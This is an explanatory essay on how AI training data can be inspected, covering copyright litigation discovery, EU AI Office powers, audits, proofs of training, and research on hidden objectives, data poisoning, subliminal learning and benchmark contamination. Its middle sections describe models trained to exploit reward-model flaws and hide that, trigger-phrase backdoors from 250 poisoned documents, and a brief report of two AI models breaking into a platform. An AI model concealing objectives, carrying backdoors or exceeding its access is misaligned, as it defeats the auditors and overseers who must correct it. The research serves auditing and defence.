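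In a joint letter with OpenAI to the court in November 2024, The New York Times and other publishers said they had spent 27 person-days in the inspection room and found millions of their works, but were "nowhere near done". They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. OpenAI replied that the publishers' consultants had overwhelmed the system with malformed searches of several hundred terabytes of text. The publishers wanted OpenAI to state which works it had used. OpenAI objected that this would mean answering almost 500 million requests about nearly 20 million works.

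Later that month, the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. In July 2026 they alleged that OpenAI had been able to search its training data all along and had already looked for their content, and they asked the court to punish the company for concealing this. The motion was still pending in September. If the allegations are true, the publishers spent months on a search that OpenAI could have done for them.

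Microsoft later agreed to a similar inspection of the data it had used to post-train OpenAI's models. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) sets out the conditions:

- The publishers' lawyers and experts had to give five days' notice, show photo identification and sign a log.
- They worked on a secured laptop, without phones or cameras, and Microsoft could watch them from outside the room.
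- They could note statistics and file names but not copy any of the data.
- They could request "reasonable and limited" extracts for court filings, and Microsoft had seven business days to supply them or object.

Everything they saw was for "attorneys' eyes only", so a journalist whose articles were in the data would not normally be allowed to read the evidence. The public sees only the court filings, after the parties have blacked out the confidential parts.

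### What counted as a match

PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* describes how the Times and the Daily News group identified copies of their articles in September 2026, when they asked the judge to rule on copying without a trial. Web crawls contain shortened, updated and badly extracted copies, so the publishers needed a rule for what counted as a match. At least 80% of an article's three-word sequences had to appear in the defendants' copy, and the two texts had to share an unbroken run of 16 words. The publishers removed quotations before comparing, presumably because many newspapers print the same ones. They left weaker matches for a jury to decide.

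OpenAI puts the total at more than 10.8 million works and says the publishers' experts claim to have found only 6.3 million of them in the training data. It argues that no evidence shows it copied the other 4.5 million. Some of those may never have been in the corpus, but others may have been there in a form too altered to match. Inspectors can also examine only the datasets that still exist. Law360 reported in November 2025 that a judge in the authors' part of the litigation had ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to share their communications about deleted training datasets.

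The lawsuit has also revealed facts that no search of the text could have. OpenAI had obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles, published between 1987 and 2007, under a licence limited to non-commercial language education, research and technology development. Documents were needed to establish this because the text of the articles doesn't show how OpenAI got them or what the licence allowed.

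### The data compared with the outputs

The case also allows an unusual comparison between searching a corpus and testing the models trained on it. Experts for three of the publisher groups sent more than 250 million prompts to OpenAI's models, including some models that the public cannot use. According to OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the experts extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works, and on average less than 4.4% of each affected work. Across all the publishers, the experts' search of the data had matched about 58% of the works. The 2.6% and 58% figures both come from OpenAI, which benefits from low numbers, but the gap between them is large. An investigator with access only to the models would have missed most of the works that the data search found.

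OpenAI's expert found still fewer copies in ordinary use, with 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' works in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The publishers dispute the sample, alleging that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations and replaced a tenth of those selected. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it added a filter to block such reproductions. In later logs, the number of copies depends on how well the filter works as well as on what the model memorised.

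The main legal question is whether training on copyrighted work is "fair use", an exception in US copyright law. In September, both sides asked for a ruling, and the US government has backed OpenAI. Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties on 6 November. Five days later, he had yet to take up the question, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

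### A settlement and a judgment from outputs

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024, and the decisive evidence in the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, was about how the company acquired its books. Discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and had also bought and scanned printed books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was lawful but acquiring them from pirate sites was not.

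Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and a new judge approved the settlement in July 2026. AP (2026) reported that the settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) gave 15 November as the latest expected date for the first payments.

The list of books is probably the most useful disclosure that any author has had from a closed developer. The class covered books in two pirated collections that Anthropic had downloaded. An author who finds her novel on the list knows that the company had a copy, but not which versions of Claude, if any, were trained on it. The settlement also ended the case before a trial could reveal more.

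In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court inferred from ChatGPT's outputs that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over nine well-known songs whose lyrics ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court compared the outputs with the originals and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that both the memorised lyrics in the models' weights and the lyrics in the answers were unlawful copies. The judgment was open to appeal.

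The reasoning is the same as for verbatim extraction and has the same weakness. It works for lyrics that appear on hundreds of websites and that a model can recite, but it would not have helped the owners of most of the articles in the Times case.

### What the EU's AI Office can demand

A regulator can act without waiting for someone to sue. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) lists the four articles that give the Office its powers. The articles differ in how directly they concern the training data.

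| Article | Power | Relevance to training data |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Providers must keep technical documentation that covers the type, origin and selection of their data |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Access can extend to source code; the article does not mention the corpus |
| 93 | Order corrective measures, including withdrawal of the model | Could follow from a problem with the data |
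| 101 | Impose fines | Covers refusals and misleading answers |

Article 91 also lets the office ask for any further information it needs to assess compliance. It could arguably use this power to demand a full list of crawled websites, which no provider has included in its public summary, or a sample of the corpus to check the summary against. The European Union's AI Act (2024) also lets the office bring in independent experts to carry out evaluations.

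The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. It asked over 30 providers about their security and copyright practices, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk received additional questions. A company can describe its copyright practices without handing over any of its corpus, so the requests are a step towards checking what developers publish, but not yet an inspection of the data.

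Whether the office can go further depends partly on its resources. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain called the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030. The office also needs to know what to ask about. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The office now has channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. Someone who prepared the training data is much more likely than a user to know that a summary of it has left something out.

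Even a thorough inspection would tell the public only as much as the office chose to publish, and the Act protects trade secrets.

### What auditors get to see

Private auditors have no such powers. They see what the developer agrees to show them, usually under a contract that limits what they can publish.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only send prompts has to guess which ones might cause a failure, while an auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely. An auditor with access to each component can test the model without its filters and find out whether the model or the filters prevented a bad answer. A black-box audit can also be misleading, because a model's explanations of its own answers are often unreliable.

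Casper and colleagues want auditors to see training data and documentation too, since auditors can use these to trace a problem to its source. For example, an auditor who finds that a model gives worse medical advice in one language could check how much medical text in that language the training data contained.

Developers object that wider access could leak their secrets or let someone steal the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors either run their tests remotely, while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work in a secure facility. The experience in San Francisco suggests that this is feasible but that its value depends on the terms of access. An auditor who cannot install her own software, or whose searches the developer can stop, may learn little.

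*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, describes four assurance levels tied to the auditor's access. The highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The levels concern safety and security practices, and training data serve mainly as evidence about them. An auditor might examine the corpus to check a developer's claim that it had filtered out dangerous biology, but even at the highest level of assurance, an author would not learn whether the corpus included her book.

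The Illinois law SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law with such a requirement. Like laws in California and New York, SB 315 covers safety frameworks and incidents. Auditors would probably look at training data only where a developer's own safety commitments depend on them, so the law is unlikely to open the data to inspection for copyright or privacy purposes.

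### A training record that others can check

All these inspections share a problem: the developer supplies the data, and the inspector has to trust that they are the data it trained on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to test this. They call it a proof of training data. The developer keeps a record during training, which a verifier can later check in parts:

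1. The developer calculates hashes of its dataset and training code and deposits them with the verifier, so that any later change would show.
2. It commits in advance to a random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. This stops it from starting with weights that it has secretly trained already.
3. It saves checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals.
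4. After training, it gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints.
5. The verifier picks some segments of the run. For each one, she loads the checkpoint at the start, trains on the data listed for that segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Repeating one per cent of the larger Olmo 3 model's main training run would take about 11 hours on the same machines, compared with 47 days for the whole run. The result will not match the original exactly, because processors round numbers in slightly different ways, so the verifier has to allow for a small difference.

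The researchers also found a cheaper check that she can run on every segment. A model briefly predicts text better just after training on it, then partly forgets it. The verifier can measure this without any retraining:

extra drop = (fall in error on the listed data) − (fall in error on unseen data)

Suppose that between two checkpoints the average error falls from 3.10 to 2.95 on the listed data and from 3.08 to 3.05 on unseen data. The error fell by 0.12 more on the listed data, which suggests that the model learned from that data in that segment. If the developer had listed harmless documents but trained on something else, the difference should be close to zero. This is membership inference under much better conditions than an outsider normally has, because the verifier can compare the model immediately before and after it trained on the text. In experiments on small language models,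 including a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat.

A well-designed commitment could also answer membership queries. The developer can arrange the hashes of its documents in a Merkle tree, combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole corpus. To prove that an essay is one of 3.2 billion documents, the number in OLMo 2's training data, the developer needs to reveal only about 32 hashes. If the tree is sorted, the developer can also prove that an exact text is absent by showing the two neighbouring hashes that the text's hash would fall between. But a copy with one extra comma would have a completely different hash, so an author could not rely on a negative answer.

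### Proofs that keep the data secret

Choi and colleagues' method requires the verifier to see the data, which developers are reluctant to allow. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by proving mathematically that a calculation was done correctly while revealing nothing else about the inputs. A developer could use one to show that running a certain algorithm on a dataset with a certain hash produced weights with another hash.

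Zero-knowledge proofs of training take far too much computation to be practical for language models. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on an image model with 10 million parameters. Proving a single training step on 16 images took 15 minutes. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days to prove, and the smaller Olmo 3 model has 700 times as many parameters. The proof took up 1.63 megabytes, and a verifier could check it in about a tenth of a second, however long the training had been. Proving that a model produced a particular answer is more manageable. Another 2024 system, zkLLM, did this for a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes.

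Secure hardware requires much less computation. Processors that can attest to which model they are running could, in principle, also sign a statement of the weights they started from and the hash of the data they trained on. A large training run uses thousands of processors that constantly exchange results, so the connections between them would need protection too. Neither approach helps if the developer kept no such record during training.

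### Why completeness is harder to prove

The test based on brief memorisation works only on listed documents. Retraining can reveal unlisted documents, because extra data would push the weights away from the expected result, but only if those documents were used in a segment of training that the verifier checks.

An inspector who retrains ten random segments of a 1,000-segment training record has about a 65% chance of picking at least one altered segment if the developer slipped extra text into 100 of them. If the developer put all the extra text into one segment, the chance is 1%. She might also miss a very small addition because she has to tolerate rounding differences. These limits matter most for hidden backdoors, which may need little data. Secret training on a million books would be harder to hide.

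A proof of every training step, from the random starting weights to the final ones, would close this gap, because no unlisted text could then have changed the weights. But the developer could still have had another model paraphrase a million novels beforehand and listed only the paraphrases. The training record would be accurate and complete without including any of the novels. Finding out where the paraphrases came from would again require the documents and witnesses that the parties fought over in the Times case.

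## What full access reveals and what it misses

An auditor with a complete training record could check whether it included a given novel, but would find it much harder to predict the model's behaviour from that record. Researchers study this difficulty by deliberately training unusual behaviour into models and checking which inspection methods reveal it.

### A model trained to hide its objective

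Marks and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models used in preference training and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and published it with its training data. Their version went through three stages:

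1. It trained on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for answers that recommend films or contain unnecessary decimals.
2. It trained on pairs of answers, in which the better answer was the one that exploited more of the biases.
3. Another AI tried to make it reveal its objective, and further training taught it not to.

After the third stage, the model almost never revealed the objective, even when the AI questioning it already had that information. Marks and colleagues had more success with the original model. When they had it write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4% when they had it continue a text about "the assistant". At those rates, an auditor who took 100 samples would have a 70% chance of finding at least one clue with the first method and would be nearly certain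 to find one with the second. Both methods failed on the rebuilt model.

The training data would have made the audit far easier. The documents describe the biases explicitly, and the third stage's data marks admissions as the worse answers, so a search for "reward model" would probably have uncovered both the objective and the attempt to hide it.

The training documents also help interpret the model's internals. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features. One feature was active both where the model exploited a bias and on the training documents that described the biases. The researchers do not know whether this feature would have helped auditors who did not already know the answer.

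Even so, an auditor could not have fully predicted the behaviour from the data. The team kept five of the biases out of the second stage, but the model exploited those too. A version trained only to imitate the high-scoring answers, without the low-scoring ones for contrast, did not exploit those five. How far a behaviour spreads therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the data, and an auditor has to test the model to find out.

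### Comparing the auditor's tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and one correct guess counted as success.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
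|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Results of a standard set of test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A second AI that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker concealment training. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

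The agent had no tool for viewing the training data. That data would have been revealing for the models trained on conversations, which were also harder to audit. Half of the 6,000 conversations used to teach each behaviour demonstrated it, so a random sample of ten would almost certainly include an example. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent with access to the fine-tuning data and to the model before and after fine-tuning. This agent can look for a suspicious pattern in the data, then check whether the two versions of the model respond to it differently.

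### How few documents can matter

A developer's full corpus may contain far fewer telling examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

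The added documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest corpus was

250 × 1,680 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, the share was 0.0035%.

An auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would almost certainly miss all 250. If documents average 1,400 tokens, roughly the figure for OLMo 2's training data, the largest corpus contains about 186 million documents, and she would have a 1.3% chance of finding even one of the 250. For a 95% chance, she would have to read about 2.2 million, which would take 18 working years at a minute each. A sample of 10,000 would be large enough to measure coverage, however. If 5% of the corpus's documents were in Welsh, she could estimate that share to within about 0.4 percentage points.

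An auditor with the whole corpus could search it instead of sampling, but only if she knew what to look for. Testing the model has a similar weakness, because a model trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger phrase behaves normally until someone uses that phrase. Searching the data for odd phrases could help by giving testers possible triggers to try.

Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours and did not test whether they survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect of the poisoning. The researchers also did not test corpora of several trillion tokens, so 250 poisoned documents may not be the right number for a leading commercial model.

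### Preferences hidden in numbers

An auditor could at least recognise gibberish if she came across it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, she could read every training example and see nothing unusual. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual experiment:

1. A system prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
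2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of random numbers.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, leaving 10,000.
4. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on these answers without seeing the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

How often the student names the cat can depend on how its weights are allowed to change during training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) used 25,800 sequences. A student whose weights could all change freely named the cat 3% of the time, while one trained through a low-rank adapter, which restricts how the weights can change, named it 87% of the time.

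Nief and colleagues concluded that such adapters cause the effect. Feng and colleagues dispute this, because student models without adapters can also acquire the preference, though they need far more data. Using adapters is a common way to customise a model and takes little compute, so the effect matters whichever group is right.

The preference can also be hard to find by testing. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With the same prompt, 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. Without a system prompt, 13.0% did, compared with 8.9% before training.

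### Why the starting model matters

A teacher model's preference transfers to a student through numbers most strongly when both start as the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured this with small Pythia models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
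|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Random starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| The order of the training data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting point is therefore not strictly necessary, as earlier results had suggested, but without it the effect is usually small.

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation is easiest to follow for a single small training step. Suppose that acquiring the preference moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its output on some unrelated prompt then changes by about JΔ, where J is a matrix of how strongly each weight affects each output. A student with the same starting weights takes one step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's new output. It moves by

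s = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

Δ · s = η ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the student cannot move in a direction opposed to the teacher's, whatever the prompt is about.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Let a be its preference for owls and a + b its output on a number task. The teacher and student both start with both weights at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its a to 1, so its number output also rises to 1. The student trains only to match that output, which moves both its weights to 0.5 and gives it a preference for owls too. A student that starts with a = 0 and b = 2 has a number output of 2, so matching the teacher lowers both weights by 0.5 and makes its preference for owls negative.

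The theory covers one training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora tested whether the overlap lasts in a small image classifier in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). In this set-up, described in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the network has extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits, and the student then learns to copy only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Kitkana and Arora found that the overlap stayed weakly positive throughout training and helped the student acquire the teacher's trait.

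*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the teacher's prompt shifts the model's internal activity in a particular direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in a similar one. Undoing the student's shift in that direction removed over half of the acquired behaviour. In a different model, the same preference corresponds to a different direction, which has different side effects on numbers. This would explain why transfer between models is weak.

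### Finding a trait that readers cannot see

The numbers contain information about the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random draws that matched only how often it used each number. These draws preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. An auditor with numbers from an unbiased copy might notice the different frequencies, but she would not learn from them that the preference was for cats.

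In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered the preference using both the data and the model that produced it. They searched for the system prompt that would make that model most likely to produce the numbers in the data. In theory, no other prompt can fit the data better, on average, than the one the model originally received. Their program first adjusts a separate list of numbers that stands in for the prompt, then asks the model to put that list into words and keeps the wording that fits the data best. It named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Another AI, which saw examples of the data and proposed prompts over many rounds, did not name it in any run.

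An auditor can also examine the student model without its training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) uses the changes in the student's weights to identify the traits it acquired. For closed models, either method would require the developer's cooperation.

### Why screening each example is not enough

Some hidden preferences leave traces that people can read. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of continuing number sequences. Filters remove every answer that seems to reveal the preference, yet students still acquire it, even when they start from a different model. In later checks, people and AI judges could often identify the preference from the remaining answers.

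Other effects depend on the whole dataset. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating on programming tasks. Under one system prompt, it gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, close to the untrained model's rate. When they added clean examples until only 20% of the data showed cheating, the rate under that prompt rose to 16%. A screen that checks examples one at a time cannot detect such an effect. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) also showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

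### Which questions the data can answer

Data inspection works best for questions about the corpus itself. Questions about behaviour need tests, although the data can suggest what to test.

| Question | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Is this article in the corpus? | A search of the data |
| Is it absent? | A search of the complete data, which may still miss a paraphrase |
| Did the developer have a licence? | Contracts and acquisition records, matched to the data |
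| How well does the corpus cover a language or subject? | A large random sample |
| Will the model answer questions on that subject correctly? | Tests, with coverage as a guide |
| Does it behave differently after a certain phrase? | Tests of unusual phrases found in the data |
| Did it inherit a trait from another model? | Tests under several system prompts, and the identity of the model that wrote the data |

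The EU's template already asks providers to name the models whose output they trained on. For the last question, those names may be more useful to an auditor than the output itself. The auditor might also need to know how these "teacher" models were trained. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference.

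## When trust in outputs is warranted despite opacity

Few users of generative AI see training records or auditors' reports, but they still have to decide whether to believe its answers. People often have good reason to rely on things they cannot inspect, such as aircraft and blood tests. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to work out when such reliance is reasonable, but whether generative AI meets their conditions depends partly on facts that developers keep secret.

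### What makes trust warranted

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) define trust in terms of a "contract", which is what a user expects of a system, such as giving the right dose or not discriminating by race. A user trusts the system if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts the risk that it won't. The system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, and her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

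The cause of trust matters because people can trust an accurate model for the wrong reason. A company with a large budget can afford both an accurate model and an attractive interface, so the two often go together. Someone who trusts the product because of its interface would trust it just as much if the model got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

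Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. Suppose users follow 80% of a system's answers, and researchers then replace the system with a version that makes far more mistakes. If users now follow only 45%, much of their original trust was warranted, but if they still follow 80%, little or none of it was.

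Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand how the system reached its answer and to recognise the reasoning as good. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Chatbot users mostly have to rely on extrinsic trust, because a model's explanation of its answer may not describe what it computed.

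The evidence for extrinsic trust can be an expert's opinion, a record of real use or a set of test questions. The evaluation has to be trustworthy too. Jacovi and colleagues set a strict standard under which only a system able to keep the contract should be able to pass. An exam fails this standard if a model can pass it by memorising the answers, without being able to answer new questions.

### Secrecy and complexity

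*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all the elements that matter for judging its result. The process is essentially opaque if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, but the definitions also fit chatbots.

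Generative AI can be opaque because of secrecy or complexity, and disclosure removes only the opacity that comes from secrecy. A company's list of crawled websites is opaque to its customers, but not to the employees who can read it. The calculation behind an answer is opaque to everyone. The larger Olmo 3 model, which is fully open, performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or 64 billion in total. Someone who checked one operation per second would need about 2,000 years to check a single token.

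In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) examines what even skilled people may not know about a program, leaving secrecy aside. Creel distinguishes functional transparency (knowing which algorithm the program follows), structural transparency (knowing how the code carries out the algorithm) and run transparency (knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular data and hardware). The table applies these three kinds of transparency to chatbots.

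| Transparency | What secrecy hides in a closed chatbot | What complexity hides even in an open one |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The training algorithm | The rules that the network learned |
| Structural | The code | How billions of weights work together |
| Run | The training corpus, the model that answered, the system prompt | How the corpus shaped this answer |

Hidden data and hidden model choice are mainly failures of run transparency. Creel's example is software that helps courts predict whether a defendant will reoffend, partly from previous arrests. If the police arrest one racial group more often for the same crimes, the predictions will be biased. Nobody could find this problem by reading the algorithm or the code, because it comes from how the police produced the data.

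Humphreys argued that scientists should stop insisting on transparency where they cannot have it. Creel replies that partial transparency is often possible and can be enough for a particular purpose. This leaves open which facts a user needs to decide whether to trust an answer.

### Reliable processes

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that people can be justified in believing a computer's results without following the computation. Its theory, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In Goldman's example, a good cup from a reliable espresso machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. This holds even if the drinker doesn't know how the machine works.

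For computer simulations, Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable:

- **Verification and validation**, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world.
- **Robustness analysis**, which checks whether sufficiently different models give the same result.
- **The history of the methods**, including their failures.
- **Expert knowledge**, which is fairly weak evidence by itself.

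Goldman's theory does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that researchers who rely on one of these sources need reasons to consider that source reliable too. A test score, for example, is weak evidence of reliability if the test is poor. They do not say at what point researchers can stop giving further reasons.

Asking several chatbots the same question is a simple form of robustness analysis. If three models each answer 10% of questions wrongly, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only one question in 1,000. If they learned the same mistakes from the same web pages, they could all be wrong on one in ten. A user who cannot see the models' training data cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth. Comparison works better when the systems have less in common. Creel describes how cosmologists compared two standard software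 packages, written in different programming languages, and found previously unknown coding errors.

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and redefines reliability as a tendency to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, so a list of past successes is not enough to show it. Evidence of reliability includes how developers collect and curate their data, whether the system fits established scientific knowledge, and how research communities assess the system. Users can therefore ignore the billions of operations behind an answer, but they still need some facts about the data, and developers of closed models disclose few.

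High accuracy can also mislead. The computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photos to separate criminals from other people, and it achieved an AUC of 0.954. Durán argues that this result still gives no reason to believe that someone is a criminal because of their face, since what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions.

Humphreys later also objected that a single terrible error can destroy trust in a system without noticeably changing its accuracy. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that such errors occur when some of the evidence for reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and sets out conditions for suspending or revising a judgement that a system is reliable. This helps investigators more than the person harmed. A wrong film date and a lethal dose each count as one mistake in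 average accuracy, so users also need to know how bad the mistakes are.

### What a test score depends on

A chatbot's test score is good evidence about its next answer only if:

1. the test questions, or close equivalents, were not in the training data;
2. the model answering now is the one that took the test, with similar settings;
3. the new question resembles the test questions.

Contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, breaks the first condition. Suppose a model has a published score of 95% on a 100-question test, and it correctly answered every question that was in its training data. If 40 of the questions were in the training data, the model answered 55 of the other 60 correctly, or 92%. If 80 were, it answered 15 of the other 20 correctly, or 75%.

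OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how serious this has become. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair 500 real faults in open-source Python software. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. Because GPT-5 could see the answers, another model checked that it had not revealed too much. For some problems, every model could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the task. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

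GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one, the hidden tests required a setting to have a specific name, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included that name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The best published score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the problems and stopped reporting scores.

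Training data can still contain benchmark problems after exact copies are removed. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem as a test question in different words or code. For example, one test question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different function that does the same job.

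Researchers searched all of Olmo's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming competition site CodeForces. The search probably undercounted duplicates, because the language model that judged the matches missed some. Standard filters look mainly for shared strings of text, and the best of them removed only 6.5% of the duplicates. The researchers also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of a logic test in the reinforcement-learning data, an error that Olmo's developers have since corrected.

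To measure the effect, the researchers trained models on data in which about four items in 10,000 were rewritten questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. They estimate that such duplicates are about this common in real training data. Scores on other MuSR questions, which had no duplicates in the training data, rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In their wider experiments, scores on related tests mostly did not rise, so the models seem to have improved at a particular test rather than at reasoning in general.

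That conclusion is less certain for MuSR than for the other tests. Olmo scored 28% on the related test, where guessing would get about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to reveal a real improvement. The researchers also found no MuSR duplicates in the parts of Olmo's corpus they searched. Their experiment shows how large the effect can be, but it doesn't show that Olmo's published MuSR score was too high.

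Silent model changes break the second condition, and a user may not notice them.

The third is harder to judge than it looks. Jacovi and colleagues compare two models that are each right half the time. One is right at random, and the other is right mainly on certain kinds of cases. Only the second is useful, and only to someone who knows which cases those are. Which subjects a chatbot gets right depends partly on how often its training data covers them. Two drugs may seem equally ordinary to a patient even though one appears in a thousand times as many training documents.

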